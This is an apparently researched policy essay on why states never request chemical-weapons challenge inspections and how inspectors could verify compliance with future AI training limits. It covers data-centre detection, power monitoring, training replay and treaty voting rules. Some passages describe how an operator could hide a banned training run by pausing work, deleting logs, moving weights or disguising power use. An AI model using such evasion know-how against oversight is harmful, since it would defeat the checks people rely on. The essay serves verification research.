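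The objection that has gained the most force is that open-source evidence can be fabricated. The cover of the Berkeley Protocol is a fake satellite image made with AI, and in 2026 a forger can produce a convincing video with little effort. A careful forger could even include the right landmarks and calculate the shadows, so a video's apparent consistency is weaker evidence than it used to be. Investigators need corroboration from outside the file, such as a satellite company's own archive, an exporter's paperwork or chlorine damage to a metal valve. The refinery videos have some corroboration of this kind. The messages attributed to Burhan have no landmarks or shadows to check, and they deserve less weight until an independent laboratory has examined the phones.

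### Using public evidence in a request

An accuser can cite public evidence to avoid revealing its own intelligence. From September 2026, any government could have named chlorine and Merowe airport by citing a newspaper, without exposing an agent or an intercepted call.

No government has used this opportunity to request a challenge inspection. Human Rights Watch called for one in October 2025, but by the end of November 2026 states had only requested clarification. By then the newspapers' information about Merowe was two years old, and the army had reportedly received orders to remove the evidence. An accuser would want to know where any remaining munitions were before choosing a site for inspectors, and would probably still need its own intelligence to find out.

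## Why states do not ask for inspections

States have used nine of the ten procedures in this table. They have never used the challenge inspection, even though it gives investigators a stronger right of entry than any other procedure a single state can start.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Must the accused consent? | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC challenge inspection | Any party | 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members | No | 0 |
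| CWC request for clarification | Any party | Nobody, but the accused writes the answer | No | Several directly between states; at least 1 through the Council |
| CWC technical assistance visit | The state that holds the evidence | That state or the Director-General | No | At least 6 over alleged attacks since 2018 |
| OPCW and UN teams in Syria | The Director-General, Security Council or Conference | A veto, for the team under the Security Council | In practice, for entry | 3 teams |
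| BWC consultative meeting | Any party | Nobody, but any party can block a finding | No | 2 |
| BWC complaint to the Security Council | Any party | The Security Council | No | 1, with no investigation |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any UN member | The Secretary-General or the host country | Only if it is the host | About 11 on chemical weapons, 0 on biological |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Usually a party to the conflict | A party that withholds consent | Yes, unless it accepted in advance | 2 |
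| OSCE Moscow Mechanism | One state with 5 or 9 others | Nobody | Only for entry | At least 18 |
| Human Rights Council commission | A majority of the Council | The same majority | Only for entry | 36 |

Robert Mathews, who helped draft the CWC on Australia's behalf, writes that some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. That would have meant 15 to 20 by the spring of 2002.

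### The accusations against Iran

States did suspect violations. In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that challenge inspections were an "indispensable tool". In April 2003 the United States told the CWC's first review conference that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents.

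Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States never requested an inspection. Cuba didn't request one either, though Tucker notes that it had accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantánamo Bay.

The alleged Iranian stockpile was large enough to justify a request. Asada writes that the treaty's negotiators reportedly considered one tonne a militarily significant quantity. But a request has to name a site, and an estimate of a stockpile's size does not identify one. Asada gives several other possible reasons why the United States did not request an inspection, including its wider relations with Iran.

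### Protecting intelligence sources

A request for an inspection must include some grounds for suspicion, and those grounds could expose an agent or an intercepted call. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2017) argues that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. The paper studies intelligence sharing with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After reforms made the agency better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and nuclear violations became less common.

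The IAEA also gained wider rights to visit sites in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not fully explain the fall in violations, though it explains the increase in sharing more convincingly. The OPCW is less able to keep requests secret, because each one goes to all 41 Council members. The experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop expected that whatever the Council discussed would reach the members' governments and probably leak.

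However, an accuser can limit what it discloses by relying on press reports in the request and having its observer give the inspectors more sensitive details in confidence. Some risk remains, because inspectors who walk straight to one locked room may alert the accused to an informer. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

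Governments may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to their sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a treaty by showing how common cheating is and making other states feel more threatened. They therefore expect governments that want to uphold the rules to publicise violations selectively. This could explain why some suspicions never become public, but not the Iranian case, in which the United States had already made its accusation public.

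### What a null result means

An inspection that finds nothing may leave the accuser worse off. Asada points out that the public might take a failure to find a violation as proof that none exists. The United States would then find it harder to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected, so it might prefer to leave the suspicion unresolved.

Suppose an accuser thinks a breach is 80% likely, and an inspection would prove a real breach 40% of the time. In 100 such cases, 80 accused states would be guilty and 20 innocent. Inspectors would prove 32 of the breaches and find nothing in the other 68 cases, but in 48 of those, or about 71%, the accused would be guilty. Finding nothing should therefore lower the accuser's estimate only from 80% to 71%, yet the accused will claim that the inspectors have cleared it.

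If a state thinks there is an 80% chance that another state has breached a treaty, and an inspection would prove a real breach 80% of the time, then finding nothing would lower the estimated chance of a breach to about 44%. An accuser that vouched for the inspectors' thoroughness beforehand will therefore find it harder to explain away such a result.

The workshop experts recommended that the accuser lower expectations at the start by saying that inspectors could realistically hope for a "whiff of cordite" rather than a smoking gun. The accuser could also request another inspection, since the treaty does not limit the number of requests. With a 40% chance of detection each time, two null results would reduce the estimate to 59% and three to 46%. But this assumes that the inspections are independent, and a state that hid its weapons once would have learned something about how to do it again.

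### Time to remove the evidence

Under the treaty, an accused state can have five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. The workshop experts saw other opportunities to remove evidence. In one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift while the inspectors were watching the exits. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large lorries carrying drums. Someone could have driven out with incriminating documents in a personal car, which inspectors are not allowed to search.

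Some evidence lasts much longer than five days. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it can leave unusual compounds in wood, cloth, concrete and soil. Those traces would help show that someone had released or handled a chemical, but would be less useful for finding sealed munitions that the accused had moved.

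The delay is also a poor explanation for why governments have asked for clarification instead. Such a request warns the accused state too, and governments worried about losing evidence would not spend months exchanging notes first.

### Retaliation and the charge of abuse

States may hesitate to request an inspection because the accused state could request one in return. Asada thinks this could have worried the United States in particular, because a President who used American law to refuse an Iranian request would have violated the treaty. The fear of retaliation is realistic, since Russia answered Britain's questions about Navalny in 2021 with its own list of questions.

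Greengarden sensibly suggests that several states make a request together, so that no single one becomes the target. He also expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, but this seems wrong. Only 15 Council members voted against Russia's proposal for a joint Salisbury inquiry in April 2018, about half the number needed to stop an inspection. If members had divided the same way over a retaliatory request from Syria, the inspection would have gone ahead.

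States with less to fear from retaliation have also held back from requesting inspections, so retaliation does not explain every case. Britain had practised receiving inspectors at its own military sites, and in 2000 it argued that challenge inspections would deter more effectively if states used them regularly. After the Salisbury poisoning, it still chose a technical assistance visit over a challenge inspection.

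A request may also look like an abuse of the treaty. India compared an inspection to entering someone else's house and said it should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". China, among others, regarded inspections as a last resort, after consultation had failed. The treaty does not require states to consult first. According to Greengarden, a draft said they "shall make every effort" to do so, but the negotiators weakened this to "should, whenever possible".

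Requesting an inspection is still politically difficult. The workshop experts thought many countries would see a request without prior talks as a "slap in the face". Consulting first makes the accuser look less aggressive, but it gives the other side time to hide evidence. Having to pay for an inspection if the request is found abusive is probably a smaller concern, since the treaty requires a two-thirds vote to charge the accuser.

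Britain tried to remove the insult in 1989 by proposing inspections that any state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries thought these too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more inspectors at their factories. Their resistance suggests that some governments object to the intrusion as well as the accusation. In 2000, South Africa suggested a "purely technical exercise" similar to Britain's proposal.

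### Cheaper substitutes

A government can often get part of what it wants without an inspection. It can impose its own sanctions, ask for clarification, or invite the OPCW to analyse samples on its own territory. None of these requires it to prove anything at a site the accused controls. Trapp and Tang suggest that the political threshold for a challenge inspection may be too high because the request is an explicit accusation and could lead to collective sanctions. They add that the OPCW long preferred to decide by consensus, which does not suit cases that need quick, firm action.

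In Syria, governments had less need to request an inspection in their own names because improvised teams were available. The availability of substitutes seems to explain more of the record than any other factor, since governments used one in almost every serious dispute. But the substitutes do not establish the same facts as an inspection. Sanctions punish a state without establishing what it has done. The United States could sanction Sudan over chemical weapons without finding out where any remaining weapons were. Samples from a victim cannot show what is in the accused state's warehouse. If governments mainly wanted the facts, they would probably have asked for at least one inspection when the substitutes failed. They did not, which suggests that punishing the accused and winning support from other governments often matter more to them.

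### The case for inspecting Syria

Greengarden argues that the United States, Britain and France should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after the attack on Douma. The three states aimed 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. He reasons that they knew enough about the site to draw a perimeter around it, since they had chosen it as a target. Videos from Syrian phones would have supported the request without exposing secret sources. He also counts 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the air strikes, more than enough to keep the others from blocking an inspection.

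OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah twice, under a Council decision of November 2016 that ordered regular visits. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017 but did not admit the team until 25 February, 37 days later, citing security concerns. The inspectors did not see every area. They returned in November 2017. On both visits, they found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and no activity that broke the treaty.

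A challenge inspection would have put Syria under a much tighter deadline and allowed an American observer to attend. But Greengarden is too confident that exit monitoring would have prevented Assad from moving weapons unseen, since Syria would have kept the first records itself. Inspectors might also have found chlorine cylinders at Barzah without being able to show that they were for weapons, because chlorine has many legitimate uses and is not a scheduled chemical.

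American officials also said after the strikes that Assad's chemicals were scattered far beyond the three targets, with some believed to be in schools and apartment buildings, so an inspection of Barzah alone would have had a fairly low chance of finding them. The discoveries since Assad fell show that Syria had weapons to find, but not that inspectors would have found them at Barzah in 2018.

The earlier null results did not prevent the three governments from attacking Barzah five months later. This suggests that a null result may restrict a powerful state less than Asada feared. It may still weaken the state's case, since the OPCW's findings gave critics a reason to question the choice of target, and Syrian scientists said the centre worked on medicines.

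Greengarden thought in 2019 that it was not too late to request a challenge inspection in Syria. Zanders told him that states would want "to return to business as usual" and would restore Syria to good standing without formally condemning it. The OPCW did condemn Syria in 2021, but it relied on evidence from its attribution team, without a challenge inspection.

### When a request is worth making

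An accuser's choice can be reduced to a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability of a breach and *d* the chance that an inspection would prove a real one. Proof is worth *B* to the accuser and a null result costs it *L*. Disclosing its information costs *S*, whatever the inspectors find. The probability of proof is *pd*, so the accuser should ask only if

*pdB* > (1 − *pd*)*L* + *S*.

With *p* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.4, the probability of proof is 0.32. Dividing both sides by 0.32, *B* must exceed about 2.1*L* + 3.1*S*. If a null result and disclosure each do one unit of harm, proof must be worth more than about 5.3 units. If *d* is 0.8 instead, *B* only has to exceed about 0.56*L* + 1.6*S*, or 2.1 units for the same harms.

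Greater certainty about the breach helps much less. An accuser that was completely sure of the breach but had only a 40% chance of proving it would still need proof to be worth more than four units. A government can therefore sincerely believe that another state is cheating and still have good reason not to ask for an inspection.

Nobody knows the value of *d*, because there has never been a real inspection. The workshop discussion suggests it could be low at a large site, where the OPCW's staff thought they could collect and analyse only five to seven samples in the 84 hours available. In a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard.

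The accuser can raise *d* by telling the inspectors more, but this also raises *S*. In the example, raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth 0.32 times the sum of *B* and *L*. If the value of proof, *B*, is five units and the loss from a null result, *L*, is one, the accuser should accept an increase in *S* of up to 1.92 units to get that improvement. An accuser that tells the inspectors too little in order to protect its sources may therefore make its own inspection fail.

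The model leaves out retaliation and the possibility of a second request. It also treats every inspection as either proving a violation or finding nothing. The workshop experts thought that a guilty state would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical shells, because obstruction would do it less harm than discovery. The accuser could then show the refusal to other governments, which would be useful but would not prove a violation. The model also assumes that inspectors never mistake an innocent state for a guilty one, and it assigns no value to discovering that an accusation was wrong.

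Its most important omission is probably the benefit to other states. If an inspection discouraged future violations, all 193 parties would gain, but the accuser would bear most of the harm from disclosure and from an inspection that found nothing. Each government might then want inspections but hope that another would request them. A joint request would help with both this problem and retaliation.

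### Whether an unused inspection deters

Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer states left the procedure unused, the more politically charged it would become, and the more proof an accuser would need. The experts at his workshop a year later thought this change had already begun. They said nobody could still describe challenge inspections as a normal part of the treaty's verification, and that people now expected the first one to expose a clear violation. They wanted one or two inspections a year, but recognised that many parties would resist lowering the threshold.

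On the other view, the procedure can work without anyone using it. Asada sees deterrence as its central purpose, because a government planning a secret factory has to consider that inspectors might demand entry. It might keep the programme small, spend money on concealment, or decide not to start. Outsiders would rarely see any of this, so the lack of requests doesn't prove that the procedure has failed. But deterrence depends on the planners believing that somebody will request an inspection and that the OPCW can respond. The budget crisis Deutsch reported gives them reason to doubt that the OPCW can.

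Syria's case shows that the procedure did not deter every party, but not whether it led other states to drop plans for a weapons programme. Records from inside governments would be better evidence. Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW boxes of documents from the Assad period. If these show that officials moved munitions or divided up production because they feared a challenge inspection, the procedure hampered the programme. If officials prepared carefully for the OPCW teams already in the country but ignored the possibility of a challenge, that would support Tucker's warning. Syria would still be an unusual case, because the Security Council had given inspectors wider powers there.

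An actual request would test more directly whether disuse has made the procedure unusable. If it has, even a well-supported request should meet fierce opposition in the Council, and other governments should be reluctant to follow with their own. Asada suggests that a state could begin by asking to inspect a friendly country over a technical question. This might make requests seem less hostile, but the workshop experts feared that a request without a real foundation could do as much damage as having no inspections at all. A request to a friendly country would also reveal little about how a hostile one would react.

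European governments did come to use another kind of challenge inspection routinely. Under a 1986 agreement on military activities, a state could request an inspection only if it doubted another state's compliance and gave its reasons. Governments carried out 21 inspections in 1994 alone, and that year's version of the agreement dropped both conditions. But these governments began using the procedure early, so their experience does not show that states can revive a procedure they have neglected for decades.

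The Moscow Mechanism is better evidence that a neglected procedure can be revived, since states returned to it after more than two decades of rare use. States can evidently resume using a procedure when enough of them want an inquiry, so the claim that disuse has made challenge inspections permanently unusable seems too strong. However, the Moscow Mechanism was easier to revive because its experts could report without entering the accused state, and the governments that started an inquiry did not risk a search that found nothing.

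## What inspectors could establish at a disputed AI site

No treaty yet limits how much AI training a state may do. Researchers have proposed several, and an accusation under one of them would probably be that a state had an undeclared data centre, had trained a model above an agreed limit, or was doing banned research at a declared site. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre exists much more easily than they could find out what its computers had been used for.

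Training adjusts the numbers inside an AI model over many rounds until the model does its task well. Compute means both the calculation this takes, measured in arithmetic operations, and the hardware that performs it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model elsewhere.

### An undeclared data centre

An accuser would first need to locate the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site must be to escape outside detection, measuring size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that few buildings of that size have. Satellites can photograph this equipment without anyone's permission. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts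 in its sample but missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a complete 100-chip site fits into a 12-metre container.

Sales records are another source. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a determined state hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimate uses public sources, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

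An inspection like the CWC's suits this accusation quite well once the accuser has an address. The accused state could remove the chips before the inspectors got in, along with the serial numbers that might show who sold them. But it could not remove a substation and a cooling plant in five days, and it would have to explain why an empty hall needed 10 megawatts of power.

### A training run above the limit

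Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^27 operations, and the accused state has a declared site with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach the limit, the site needs

10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

If the agreement copied the CWC's timetable, the accused could have five days' warning. The operator could not start and finish the training run in that time, which is less than 2% of the run's length. But it could save its work, stop training, delete the logs and set the chips to answering customers' questions, and the inspectors would then see exactly what it had declared. If it restarted from the saved copy after an 84-hour inspection, it would have lost about eight and a half days, or 3% of the run.

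A lower limit makes the delay matter more. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Limit in operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^25 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10^24 | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days |

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the large site could start and finish a banned run within the 12 hours' notice that the CWC requires before inspectors arrive in the country, and the small site could finish one before they entered the site. A low limit would cover more models, but it would make an inspection after the fact much less useful.

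### What lasts and what disappears

| Evidence | Who could see it from outside | How quickly it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Building, substation, cooling plant | Anyone with satellite images, if the site is large | Months |
| Electricity use | The power company | Seconds, but old bills remain |
| Chips | Manufacturers and sellers, through their records | Days |
| Network links | The telecoms company | Cables stay, but past traffic is lost unless someone recorded it |
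| Logs | Normally nobody | Minutes |
| Saved weights | Normally nobody | Minutes |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters, intelligence agencies | Memories last for years, but people can leave or keep quiet |

Evidence visible from outside mostly shows that the site exists and is busy. A year of high electricity bills could come from either a banned training run or a popular chatbot. The accused state may also own the power company.

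The evidence that would settle the dispute is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre could send that abroad in under three minutes. A chemical vessel can hold residue even after scrubbing, but an AI chip keeps no trace of what it has run unless someone has designed it to.

One remedy would be to forbid the accused to change anything after it receives notice. If that meant stopping work, an innocent operator with 100,000 chips would lose 12 million chip-hours in five days, and its customers would lose their service. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because nobody from outside would be there to watch.

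### Banned research at a declared site

Research may be the hardest activity to investigate. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for a good purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a bad purpose, and that the two may differ only in their code and data. An experiment might also use only a few chips for an afternoon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones would be much more intrusive.

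The staff may therefore be the best source. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, although their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A researcher can describe an experiment even after its files are deleted, but inspectors visiting from abroad for three days may struggle to find the right person to interview.

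To check an operator's account, inspectors would have to look at code, data or weights, which are also what the operator most wants to protect. Managed access depends on separating secrets from evidence, but at an AI laboratory the same file may be both.

### Sealing the records in advance

Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early attempt to deal with both deletion and secrecy. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to match each snapshot to a declared run. The inspectors would receive hashes of the transcripts, and the two sides would securely re-run parts of the training to check the match.

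The sample could be small. If a banned run used 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of those 5,000 about 95% of the time. This assumes that every chip used in the run had saved a snapshot and that inspectors could reach any chip they picked. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed this kind of proof of training as needing research and development.

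*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording device that would sit on a data centre's cables instead of in its chips. It would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the other side. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. An operator could still delete a file, but its hash would remain as evidence that the file was missing.

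This is a design, and the paper proposing it estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration. It would make it harder to send the results of a hidden training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would have to make sure that nothing left another way.

### Watching the power supply

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Answering customers' requests produces a less regular pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether the difference shows on a single chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from running a model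 and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising the training. The software detected at least 99% of cases for three of them but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%.

A monitor can instead learn what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU, and the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. But the monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

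Inspectors may only be allowed to measure a whole building's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute for the same result. If that increase applied to a 289-day run, the run would take between 18 months and nearly three years. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model, and nobody has yet repeated the test at a real data centre.

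Power readings reveal much less about how much computation took place, because some operations need far less energy than others. The same three researchers measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a power reading alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied. At the 100,000-chip site, that would still allow hidden work equivalent to the output of 5,900 chips, which could reach 10^24 operations in about five days.

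All of these meters would have to be in place before the dispute, because a probe that inspectors brought on the fifth day would record only what the operator did from then on.

### Re-running part of the training

If the operator has kept a full record, inspectors can load the model's weights from a saved checkpoint, repeat the next few training steps and compare the result with the record. But in ordinary training, chips round off numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions varies, so repeating the same steps produces slightly different weights even when the record is accurate. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a hash mismatch after such a re-run "proves nothing".

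*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can repeat any one of its roughly 81,000 training steps on a single machine and get a result that is identical down to the last bit. However, training ran about five times slower than usual. At that rate the 289-day run would take almost four years, and few developers would accept such a delay to help inspectors.

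Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested replay on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The operator seals its records before learning which steps the auditor will choose. The tests reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the prototype caught a false entry in a random audit. But a small violation would be easy to miss. If 10 of 200 steps were false, checking 10 at random would find at least one false step only 41% of the time.

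An operator could also claim that the chips had been serving customers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check this by replaying a model's answers with the same random choices, but the paper did not test it with some of the shortcuts companies use to speed up their models.

Replay can show that a declared run took place as recorded, but an operator would leave a banned run out of the records. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking a state's declarations and looking for undeclared work as separate tasks. To find undeclared work, inspectors would have to add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done, so they would again depend on the power meter, with its margin of error.

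### The sealed room

OPEN-1B's developers published everything, and ReplayAudit lets the auditor see the model. A government or company with a secret model would refuse both. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center" for such cases. Both sides would inspect its building, chips and software beforehand. The operator would send in its weights and records, the inspectors would send in their tests, and only a short answer such as pass or fail would come out. Leaking two terabytes of weights through yes-or-no answers would take 16 trillion of them.

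A smaller version can run inside a single computer. Some chips use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of what software they are running, and each side can check the statement before sending any data. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses this method to run secret tests on a secret model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions. That is a serious weakness if the accused state has the chips in its own building, and a good reason to put them in a room that both sides guard.

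Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to within a few years with a serious effort. The sealed room is still mostly at the planning stage. In 2026, for example, Cankaya and colleagues assumed that such a facility would exist to check their hashes, but left its design to others.

As an interim measure, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous checks at declared sites. Where these could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about the model it ran. But the owner would lose the use of the chip, and the inspector would still not know what it had been used for before the shutdown.

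## Institutional options for investigating disputed AI compliance

Power meters and sealed records can help settle a dispute only if somebody has the right to read them, and in December 2026 nobody did. Researchers had drafted procedures for investigating a suspected breach, borrowing most of the ideas from weapons treaties.

### What existed in December 2026

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It requires five ratifications to enter into force, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The convention sets human rights principles that governments carry out through their own laws, and it does not cover national defence. Parties should settle disputes about it through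 negotiation or other peaceful means. It gives nobody a right to inspect, and a secret training run would probably not breach it.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva a few days later. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises a press release in which the panel warned that by the time such evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

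Neither body investigates accusations, and the UN's AI panel would be a poor choice for that job. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that the panel will be useful only if it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy. Ruling on an accusation against a major power would put both at risk. The panel would also have no agreed rules to apply. Governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

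The United States and China went a little further in September 2026, when they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

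When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged their countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the promise covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, then says that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Bessent did not mention how compliance with either version would be checked.

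### A private commission

The closest precedent for a procedure between two rivals is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in December 1972 to handle questions about their first missile agreements. It met at least twice a year. Either side could raise a suspicion, and the other supplied whatever information it was willing to give. The commission had no inspectors, and each side relied on its own satellites to check what the other told it. The commission took no votes, and the two sides kept its proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them.

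This worked quite well for small disputes. In 1975 the United States asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that had apparently been tracking missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained about American shelters over missile silos, and the United States later made them smaller. Neither government had to admit wrongdoing in public.

It failed over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and conceded only in October 1989 that it broke the treaty. Throughout the dispute, both sides knew where the radar was but disagreed about what it was for. The parties to a dispute over a large data centre could easily find themselves in the same position.

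Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The new incident channel could grow into a commission of this kind if the two governments gave it permanent staff and let either side ask about compliance as well as accidents. This seems the easiest option to create because it needs no multilateral treaty. But every other country would depend on what the two governments chose to reveal, and satellites show much less about a computer than about a missile silo.

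### A treaty body with challenge inspections

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also require groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at declared sites, so an undeclared data centre above that limit would break the agreement whatever its chips were used for.

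Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, citing credible information. The request would go to an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. The Council could ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. Approval would require consensus. The accused state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, during which officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would choose the inspectors from lists drawn up in advance, and both would have to accept them. No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

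The MIRI draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) as its model, and its rules on searches and delay are stricter than the CWC's, but it reverses the voting rule. The CWC requires a large majority to stop an inspection, whereas the draft requires every Council member to agree to start one. Nothing in its inspection rules prevents the accused country from voting. The United States and China could therefore each veto any inspection of itself or a friendly country, as could any other country that joined the Council.

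The two countries would probably not sign without some protection such as the veto, and the draft's commentary openly says that its structure reflects their power. But the veto would let the accused country block an inspection in the case that matters most, where one of the two suspects the other. Excluding the accused from the vote, as the CWC does, would not help, because on a council of two the accuser would then decide alone. If the governments could accept that, they might as well drop the vote and give each side a fixed number of inspections by right, with the limit of 20 a year as protection against harassment.

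*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a model for AI. Under that system, a panel hears a complaint unless every member, including the complainant, agrees that it should not, so an accused state cannot stop a case. The losing side can still obstruct the case later, and in 2019 American objections to new judges left the appeals body unable to hear cases.

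The MIRI draft also allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. These are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure, but a party with credible evidence can take them on its own authority. The Council reviews them only afterwards, again by consensus. So if China blocked an inspection, the United States could not send inspectors but might be able to claim a right to bomb the site, and could then veto any finding against itself. China could do the same if the United States blocked an inspection. An inspection ought to be easier to start than an air strike, and the simplest way to ensure that is to remove the veto on inspections.

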